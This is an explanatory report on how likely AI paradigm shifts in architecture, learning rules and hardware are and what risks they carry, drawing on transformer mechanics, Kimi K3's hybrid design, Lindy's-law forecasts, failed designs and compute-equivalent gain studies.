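# How likely and how risky are paradigm shifts in AI architecture and hardware?

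## What would count as a paradigm shift in AI

A paradigm shift in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in the basic recipe for building AI systems. The leading systems of 2026 mostly share one recipe, in which a very large neural network of a type called the transformer learns first from human-written text and then from tasks with rewards. The network runs on digital chips, and its internal numbers stay fixed once it is released to users. Researchers disagree about how long this recipe will last and, less visibly, about what would count as its end. A machine that kept learning during use, on a chip that calculates with light, would clearly be a new paradigm, while the same network with a longer memory clearly would not. Most current work falls between these cases, so any estimate of how likely a shift is depends on where the estimator draws the line.

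### The current paradigm, step by step

A neural network is a large calculation done in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes simple connected units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, without anyone writing the rules by hand.

The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) contain an example small enough to follow. The network has nine adjustable numbers, and it should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A cost function $J$ measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The program nudges each number $w$ a little, records how the cost responds, and then moves every number a small step $\eta$ downhill:

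$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}$$

With this method, called gradient descent, the toy network finds a good solution in only one of every three or four attempts, even after 100,000 steps. Success depends on its random starting point. Nudging numbers one at a time to find each slope is impractical with trillions of them, so large networks use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to find all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

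The transformer is one way of arranging the layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector. Earlier networks for text were mostly recurrent: they took in tokens one after another and carried a running summary forward. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and relied on attention, which lets each token draw directly on any other. The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for relevance. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

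$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. If a token's scores against three others are 2, 1 and 0, it takes about 67% of its new content from the first, 24% from the second and 9% from the third.

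In training, an attention layer has the advantage of handling all positions in a text at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A recurrent layer needs $n$ sequential steps for a text of $n$ tokens. Vaswani's team trained a model for three and a half days on eight processors, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems. The drawback is that an attention layer compares every token with every other. This takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors that represent the tokens, against $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs fewer operations only when $n$ is smaller than $d$, as it was for single sentences in 2017.

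Pretraining comes first and gives the model its broad knowledge. At each position in a large body of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics or tensor processing units, which are digital chips specialised for this arithmetic.

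The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. At this stage, models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube", while one with it listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered coffee beans.

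Then the developer stops training and releases the model. From that point the weights are frozen, so a conversation changes what the model computes but not the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the 2024 definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". Developers do release new versions and connect models to databases of recent facts, but each version is fixed, and people can test it before release.

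### Four layers that could change

A shift could occur on any of four layers of this recipe.

- The architecture, or how the network's calculations fit together. One candidate is Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size.
- The learning rule, or how the weights get their values. A candidate here is training without backpropagation, for example through local adjustments at each connection.
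- The time at which learning happens. The candidate is continual learning, in which a system goes on changing through its own experience after release.
- The hardware. Optical processors, which multiply matrices with light, are one candidate.

The layers can change separately. An optical chip could in principle run an ordinary transformer, and an ordinary transformer could go on learning after release. But the layers also depend on one another. Vaswani and colleagues preferred their form of attention to a rival of similar theoretical complexity partly because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. Today, a new design in one layer still has to be good enough to make up for years of tuning in the others. The developers of Mellum 2, a model that completes code in a programmer's editor, tried several designs that mix attention with recurrent layers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)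 records that all of them were slower than plain attention on short inputs, partly because updating the recurrent state takes more arithmetic at short lengths and partly because the supporting software was much less polished.

### Evolution or shift

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, as does the lead author, distinguish paradigm shifts from smaller changes most explicitly. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, is about the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They describe the current paradigm much as above, but add that the later training stages, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. For them, changes that a large research community is already pursuing on frontier-scale models count as evolutions of the paradigm. These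 include continual learning, much longer context and architectures like Mamba. Paradigm shifts are "more dramatic changes such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures". The possibilities they name are neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on nerve cells), analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They expect any shifts to come when the evolving paradigm hits a ceiling, and they call predicting them "near impossible".

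The claim that true shifts are unpredictable is probably right, but partly because of how they are defined. If a change counts as evolution once many people are working on it at scale, then most changes that forecasters can see coming no longer count as shifts. A learning rule that three people study today would be a potential shift, but the same rule would be an evolution if a thousand people were working on it and it had been used in a frontier-scale training run. The claim therefore gives little reason to think that the big changes of the next decade will come as a surprise.

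The distinction also doesn't fit questions of risk well. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution, yet a test of a frozen model stops describing the system people use once the weights change. A definition based on consequences suits this report better. In what follows, a paradigm shift means a change in architecture, learning rule, hardware or when the model learns, large enough that methods built for the old recipe no longer apply directly. An evolution leaves most of the recipe in place. Continual learning could be either, because notes that a model keeps in a text file, where people can read and delete them, are a much smaller break from the old recipe than weights that change every night.

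### What Kuhn meant, and whether the transformer qualifies

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on "normal science", which means solving puzzles with theories and tools that everyone in the field takes for granted. They ignore or explain away results that do not fit. When enough of these results accumulate, researchers lose confidence in their framework and may adopt a rival one. Kuhn used "paradigm" broadly for all of a field's shared commitments, and narrowly for an exemplar, a single admired solution that suggests new puzzles, shows how to approach them and sets the standard for judging the results. He also held that after a revolution, the new framework may fail to explain something that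 the old one had explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, apply the narrow sense to the transformer. They call it a new paradigm "in a limited but substantive Kuhnian sense", an exemplar that arose within deep learning without breaking from it. They base their argument on how the model runs. Some of its transformations are static and use numbers fixed by training. Others are dynamic, because the model computes keys and values from the current input and then uses them as weights in a further calculation. In effect, the network builds part of itself anew for each text. They illustrate this with tests in which human judges conversed with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and had to pick out the person. Judges took the model for the human in 72.8% of tests when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality, and in 35.5%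 when it had a 21-word prompt, with the same frozen weights in both cases.

The Turing-test figures support the thesis only weakly, and Giunti and Garavaglia do not offer them as a test of it. Any network's output depends on its input, and they acknowledge that earlier designs also had weights that change with the input. Their point that other architectures or neuromorphic chips could implement the same principle is more interesting for forecasting. By this standard, a successor could replace every attention layer in the transformer and still belong to the same paradigm.

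Other papers use broader categories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the history of language processing into three paradigms, symbolic, statistical and neural, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides AI in general almost identically. Under both schemes, the transformer belongs to the third paradigm. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the shift from recurrent networks to transformers as a change of era, and lists four events that could bring the next one: reliable AGI, a learning method that replaces backpropagation, AI that redesigns itself into far more capable successors, and ecosystems of AI systems that develop independently of people. Only the second is plainly a change in technique. By this list, a transformer that reached AGI through scale alone would start a new era without any new technique.

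### One model, several verdicts

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much hangs on these choices. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 69 of its 93 layers use a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention and only 24 use full attention. The 69 are recurrent in all but name. They belong to a family known as linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler product, so that the network can add each token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to a running total of fixed size:

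$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \varphi(k_t)\,v_t^{T}$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed function. Later tokens consult the total $S_t$ and never go back to the individual words. (Kimi's version adds rules for fading and correcting old contents.) *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) includes a proof that a linear-attention layer can be viewed as a recurrent layer, and then defines the mixed design as a "Hybrid Transformer".

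Using fewer full-attention layers reduces the computation needed for long texts. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens, and its vectors have 7,168 entries, so by the 2017 formulas a full-attention layer at maximum length needs very roughly 150 times as many operations as a recurrent one. However, a recurrent layer's fixed-size summary loses detail. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping some full attention, which is that it can retrieve exact content that is hard to compress into such a summary. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss as other models that use full attention in only a minority of layers, though some of them replace it with attention over a short window instead of recurrence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026)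 places Kimi K3 "very near the frontier at release", and Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

To the engineers who had to run it, Kimi K3 looked much like a paradigm shift. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the design "departs from convention in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". Attention memory only grows, so a server can store it once and share it between requests. But a recurrent state is overwritten at every token, so the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, had to rebuild its caching, scheduling and memory management. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, instead saw K3 as a scaled-up version of a model Moonshot had released the year before, with mostly efficiency tweaks. He also describes the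 November 2026 follow-up, K3.1 Pro, which keeps the 69 recurrent layers and turns the other 24 into sparse attention that selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query, so no layer still attends over the whole text as the 2017 transformer did.

| What must change for a shift | Verdict on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| The neural approach itself | No shift |
| Training by backpropagation | No shift |
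| Building some transformations from the input | No shift |
| Full attention in most layers | Shift, already complete |
| Software for running the model | Shift, at least in part |
| Methods for testing and oversight | Unsettled |

A forecaster who in early 2025 gave a 50% chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2026 could now say that one did or did not arrive, depending on which row's definition they use.

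### Whether, how suddenly, and how safe

Even with a fixed definition, "how likely and how risky?" combines three questions with different answers. The first is whether a shift will happen. The second is how sudden it would be, including whether capabilities would jump and how much warning outsiders would get. The third is whether the new systems would be safer or more dangerous than the ones they replace.

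Kimi K3 counts as a paradigm shift under the more generous definitions, though it arrived fairly gradually. Moonshot AI had published the design at 48 billion parameters before scaling it to 2.8 trillion. The company attributes an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous generation to the new architecture, together with better data and training. K3 kept the features that overseers most rely on for safety. Its released weights are fixed, and it still writes out its reasoning before it answers.

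Continual learning might reach users as an update to a familiar transformer, with no noticeable jump in ability, and still undermine every test the developer ran before release. A new learning rule could bring a large jump in ability but still produce a model that is fixed after training and as testable as before. An architecture that nobody has built yet might be easier to inspect than a transformer, which would give the developers most worried about safety a reason to speed up its development.

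## The historical record: how often AI has changed direction

Any estimate of how soon AI will change direction again rests on a list of the times it has done so before. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives a short one, made up of the landmarks on the way to today's chatbots:

- Neural networks (1950s), then networks with several layers (1967).
- Modern deep learning, which made networks with many layers work well (2010).
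- The transformer (2017).
- Chatbots, which developers trained further on people's ratings of their answers (2022).
- Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer (2024).

After 1967, the gaps between entries are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Progress may have sped up, since far more people now work on AI. But recent events also tend to look bigger than they will in thirty years, and Alexander chose his landmarks by working backward from the method that won. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic, meaning that researchers wrote down knowledge and decision rules by hand. A list written in 1985 would have included many landmarks that Alexander leaves out.

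### From invention to dominance

The dates on such lists mostly mark when an idea caught on, which could be decades after it first appeared. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and convolutional networks (the standard design for images) to 1982. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, traces deep networks to 1965 and dates their revival to 2006 or 2007, a few years before Alexander does. On either account, most of the parts existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field as a whole took about two more decades to accept them.

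Part of the delay came from support vector machines, a simpler statistical method that worked better at the time. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recalled that the method overtook backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, which had been backpropagation's showcase. After that, the machine learning community "really lost interest in backpropagation".

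Hooker puts more weight on hardware. Ordinary processors pass data back and forth to memory through a single channel, which makes them slow at multiplying large matrices, and this multiplication is most of the computation in deep networks. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at it, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for training. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines.

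The wait for the transformer was much shorter. Its central component, attention, came from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector and translated from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau's team kept a vector for every source word, so that each word of the translation could draw on any of them. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8. For the next few years, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers mostly modified the mechanism or applied it to new tasks. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues cited earlier uses of attention within a single text, for reading comprehension and summarisation, and dropped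 the recurrent part of the network altogether.

The transformer paper's results suggest that the change was gradual. On the same English-to-French test set, Bahdanau's best model scored 28.5 in 2014, the best earlier single model in the transformer paper's comparison scored 40.6, and the transformer scored 41.8. So about nine-tenths of the improvement since 2014 came before the transformer, although the later systems also had more training data. The transformer's larger advantage was faster training. It reached the general public five years after the paper, in the form of ChatGPT.

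This bears on how much warning people would get. An observer in 2016 could have read about every main ingredient of the transformer, but would have struggled to tell which of the many ideas in circulation would matter.

### Alexander's estimate

Alexander wrote his essay against a particular inference. Sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus hold that large language models will not lead to AGI without a new paradigm, and some people conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander replies that a new paradigm might not be far away either. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, the chance that a method of age $T$ survives at least another $t$ years is

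$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old. Setting $t$ to nine gives 9/18, so the median forecast is nine more years. Setting $t$ to three gives 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. For deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the median forecast is sixteen more years, and the chance of a successor reaches 25% in a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a shift as large as either of these should give a 25% chance that it arrives in the next three to five years.

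He defends the rule in an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He argues that a person who knows only how long ago something last happened should assume that they have arrived at a typical moment. If a passer-by reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because they would have had to arrive at an extraordinary moment. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

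*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) examines when this reasoning works. The astrophysicist Richard Gott applied it to the 44 plays running on Broadway on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. The intervals are so wide, however, that this result is not very impressive. For the transformer, the same method gives between three months and 351 years more. Ord also proves that, for any set of lifespans, guesses of "as long again" are too high half the time and too low half the time if they are spread evenly through each lifespan. This holds even for people, although the rule is useless for them because it gives a ninety-year-old another ninety years.

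*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tries to test the rule on a single technology, the wheeled changing huts of nineteenth-century beaches. The huts lasted about 185 years, and doubling their current age gave an estimate within 25% of that total only a quarter of the time. This doesn't count against the rule, because the same would be true of any lifespan. The estimate is within 25% of the true lifespan only when the current age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of it.

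A better reason to doubt the rule is that it applies only when the forecaster knows almost nothing. Ord notes that any knowledge of similar cases should change the answer. People also ask about the end of the transformer because AI is in the news and rival designs are appearing, so the timing of the question isn't random, and a shift could be more likely than the rule implies.

### A constant rate instead

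A forecaster could ignore the transformer's age and assume that shifts arrive at random at a steady average rate $r$. The chance of at least one shift within $t$ years is then $1-e^{-rt}$. There have been two shifts in the sixteen years since 2010, deep learning and the transformer, or one every eight years. At that rate, the chance of a shift in the next five years is $1-e^{-5/8}$, or about 46%, compared with 5/14, or about 36%, under Lindy's law.

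The 46% is somewhat too high because the sixteen-year period starts with one of its two shifts. Leaving out the 2010 shift gives one in sixteen years, or a 27% chance of a shift within five years. Counting from just after 1967 gives two in 59 years, or a 16% chance. These estimates are also imprecise. With one shift in sixteen years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate corresponds to a five-year chance of between 1% and 82%.

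The two models are also more closely related than they look. Ord supposes that the rate $k$ is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum $K$. The average chance of surviving to time $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

once $Kt$ is large. Dividing $S(T+t)$ by $S(T)$ gives $T/(T+t)$, which is Lindy's law. The transformer doesn't have to become any sturdier with age for this to hold. Each year that it survives is simply evidence that the rate of replacement is low. A forecaster who starts from the same ignorance, but also uses the fact that one shift occurred in the sixteen years after 2010, gets $1-(16/21)^2$, or about 42%. That seems the most sensible single number to draw from these dates, and it falls between the two simple ones.

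The estimated chance of another shift depends less on the choice of model than on which events count as shifts. The table shows the chance within five years, with the 2010 event included in the rate.

| What counts as a shift | Lindy's law | Constant rate since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 24% | 27% |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 36% | 46% |
| The same, plus reasoning models | 71% | 61% |
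| The same, plus chatbots trained on human feedback | 71% | 71% |

If reasoning models count as a shift, the last shift is two years old, so the Lindy median falls from nine years to two and the 25% point from three years to eight months. But these figures are for a next shift that need only be as large as reasoning training, which is an evolution of the current paradigm because it kept the transformer, backpropagation and frozen weights. Counting Kimi K3's mostly recurrent design, which is five months old, would give a Lindy figure above 90% for an even smaller kind of change. The first two rows are the relevant ones for shifts that would make existing methods inapplicable.

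A successor would also take time to become dominant after it was published. Alexander dates the transformer from the 2017 paper, so the Lindy estimate applies to the publication of a successor. If wide adoption takes two years, a successor would have to be published within three years to be dominant within five, and the Lindy chance of that is 25%. The chance would be higher if somebody has already published the successor and few people have noticed, as happened with backpropagation.

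### Candidates that did not take over

The list of landmarks also leaves out designs that attracted a lot of attention and then faded. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connected a neural network to a separate memory, a grid of numbers it could read and write. Because every step was differentiable, gradient descent could train the whole system, and in early tests the system learned simple algorithms such as copying and sorting from examples. Learning algorithms would be a large change from only recognising patterns.

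Four years later, Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven public versions of the code, none from the original team. Several broke down in training, and others learned slowly or came with no report of their speed. Their own version trained reliably, largely because they filled the memory with small constant values at the start. It learned to copy four to five times faster than a standard recurrent network, but the task was still to repeat random strings of at most twenty items.

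These machines look things up in memory much like the attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues had published a month earlier. Nearly every leading model came to use a similar lookup, but it came from the work on attention rather than from these machines.

Capsule networks date from 2017, like the transformer, and Hinton was one of their inventors. A capsule outputs a vector instead of the single number that an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object is in the picture, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. A procedure called routing links capsules for parts, such as a nose, to capsules for wholes, such as a face. The first version matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters, and many follow-up papers appeared. By 2023 the best version classified 60% of images correctly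 on ImageNet, a standard test with a large set of photographs, while the leading transformer-based and convolutional systems reached about 90%.

Hooker treats capsules as a possible example of the hardware lottery, since their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports the same problem with both the routing and the step before it. However, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found faults that better hardware would not fix. They trained 121 variants and saw no sign of the promised hierarchy of parts and wholes. The training signal also faded as it passed back through the layers, so many capsules never learned anything. In one design with sixteen capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active. Better hardware might have helped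 researchers find a remedy sooner, but the evidence suggests that the idea, in this form, failed mostly because of its own flaws.

Several attempts to build new hardware for AI have failed. Hooker describes machines from the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, that suited neural networks poorly because their designers had favoured logic programming. Chips built for neural networks followed around 1990 and were promising, but each revision needed expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and that hardware based on new materials would take ten to twenty years. The transformer's nine-year history is therefore a poor guide to optical computing, which also faces these obstacles.

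Nobody seems to have counted how many heralded designs fail for each one that succeeds. Without that number, a forecaster can't use excitement about a design to estimate its probability of success. Good results on small, artificial tasks have clearly not been enough for a design to succeed, even when it had famous backers.

### How often technologies jump

A shift in method does not necessarily bring a sudden jump in performance. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps across the history of technology and measured each by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

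AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight produced one of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group was looking for jumps. Its candidates came from about ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019).

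Two of the cases concern AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning for images. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the comparison had only two years of earlier competition data. Ten years is also a coarse threshold for AI, since a new architecture that delivered five years of progress overnight would change the whole industry but fall below it.

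New methods sometimes changed the rate of progress rather than causing a large jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, while the largest single jump was worth 25 years of progress. Large jumps were also much more common in single features, such as the size of ships, where they appeared in 11 of 16 trends, than in measures closer to what a product is for, where they appeared in none of 6. If AI follows the same pattern, a new architecture is more likely to leap ahead on a narrow measure, such as the length of text it can handle, than in general usefulness.

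In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a large jump to be quite low and found the arguments for treating AGI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

### Are new paradigms getting harder to find?

Researchers may have already found the easy ideas, in which case the next shift will take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and he expects AI systems' own contributions to speed the search further. He therefore treats the Lindy's law estimate as an upper limit on the time until the next shift.

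Ord's mathematics shows how much is at stake here. Let the yearly chance of replacement change with the method's age as $kt^{\beta}$, where the scale $k$ is again unknown. The chance of surviving another $t$ years becomes approximately

$$\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{\beta+1}$$

With $\beta=0$ this is Lindy's law, and a nine-year-old transformer has a 36% chance of a successor within five years. If extra researchers make the yearly chance grow in proportion to age ($\beta=1$), the figure rises to 59%. If ideas are getting harder to find, and the yearly chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age ($\beta=-0.5$), it drops to 20%. There have been too few past shifts to determine which value is right. Alexander's claim that the two effects normally cancel is plausible, but it supports a constant rate over an even faster one, and he gives no data for it.

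His argument about what happens after the discovery is stronger. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the leading labs now own the computers this required. A lab that found a better design in 2030 could train it at full size almost immediately if it were willing to take the risk, which Alexander thinks labs will do only when scaling stalls. Moonshot AI has already done something similar with a smaller change, when it scaled up the design behind Kimi K3. But only designs that run well on the labs' existing chips can be scaled up this quickly. A capsule network would have benefited much less, and a method that needed optical processors would have to wait for someone to build them.

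## Controlled comparisons: how much a new architecture is worth

To measure how large a past shift was, researchers train both the old design and the new one and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same result. They call the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If a recurrent network needs $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to reach some level of performance and a transformer needs $2 \times 10^{19}$, the transformer's gain is 5.

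Performance is usually measured by the loss on text that neither model saw in training. Comparing a single pair of models shows little, because either could be the wrong size for its computing budget. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, followed the usual procedure. They set five budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and trained seven to ten sizes of each design at every budget, using more text for the smaller models. For each design and budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses, and its lowest point is the best loss the design can reach with that budget. A curve through a design's five lowest points then gives its loss as a function of compute. To find the gain, they picked one loss and used the curves to compare how much compute each design needs to reach it.

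Formally, the gain is a function $f(C)$ such that the new design, trained with $C/f(C)$ operations, matches the old design trained with $C$. The gain can vary with scale, and the two main studies of the transformer's gain differ mostly on whether it does.

### What the transformer was worth

The first widely used estimate came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for loss based on model size, amount of data and year of publication. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Over the nine years from 2014, better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 22,000, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

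Their estimate for the transformer alone was a factor of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Successive gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total has to be taken on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{\log 7}{\log 20{,}000} \approx 0.20$$

A fifth of nine years is a little under two years of algorithmic progress.

By the same arithmetic, if ordinary progress multiplies efficiency by $g$ each year, a gain of $G$ is worth $\log G / \log g$ years of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for better algorithms, which gives about 11, and round down. At tenfold a year, a 7-fold gain equals about ten months of ordinary progress. Against algorithmic progress alone,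 at threefold a year, it equals about 21 months. The ten-month figure is relevant to how fast the best systems improve, and the 21-month figure to how much research the discovery replaced.

The yearly rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software alone, including better data and later training stages, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, a 7-fold gain equals between six months and 2.8 years of progress. Even 2.8 years is far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology. At threefold a year, ten years of algorithmic progress would be a 59,000-fold gain.

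### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the progress by experiment and found that most of it was missing at small scale. They trained three designs on the same web text:

- A modern transformer, with the components that are now standard.
- A "retro" transformer, in which they put back older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model encodes word positions, and the schedule for shrinking the learning steps.
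- An LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading recurrent network before 2017.

They also changed single components of a small transformer and measured the effect of each. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Better normalisation and a better optimiser (the rule for updating the model's weights) helped most, but each gave less than a twofold gain. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the full modern recipe achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

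Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap between 7.9 and 22,000 by observing that the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as both get more compute. The lead was a factor of 7.9 at a modest loss and 29 at a lower one. They estimate about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. For the step from the LSTM to an early-style transformer, they project 352 at 2023 budgets, around $10^{22}$ operations. The 2022 switch from putting most extra compute into bigger models to dividing it evenly between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything else they count, including mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, contributes a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

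The widening comes from the exponents of the fitted curves. Suppose each design's loss follows

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can get below. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$, which is a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget. Five years of refinements hardly changed the transformer's exponent, which was 0.089 for the retro version.

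A steeper slope matters more than a constant factor because compute keeps growing. A developer can match a rival's constant 7-fold advantage by spending seven times as much on compute, and that multiple stays the same at every scale. Suppose instead that a new design only breaks even with the transformer at $10^{20}$ operations, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 1.9 with every further tenfold increase in compute. At $10^{26}$ operations it would be almost 50 times as efficient, and its advantage would keep growing, so a rival who increased spending by any fixed multiple would match it only temporarily. The same design would look like a failure in a small test at $10^{16}$ operations, where it would need about 13 times as much compute as the transformer.

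### How far to trust the extrapolation

The models in this study were tiny, with at most 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude from runs of under $10^{18}$ operations (under $10^{17}$ for the LSTMs). That version's total was also more than 20,000, for a somewhat larger final budget. The total is very sensitive to the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues held the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ operations and raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, the result ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also say that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better and that they found very little earlier work on the question.

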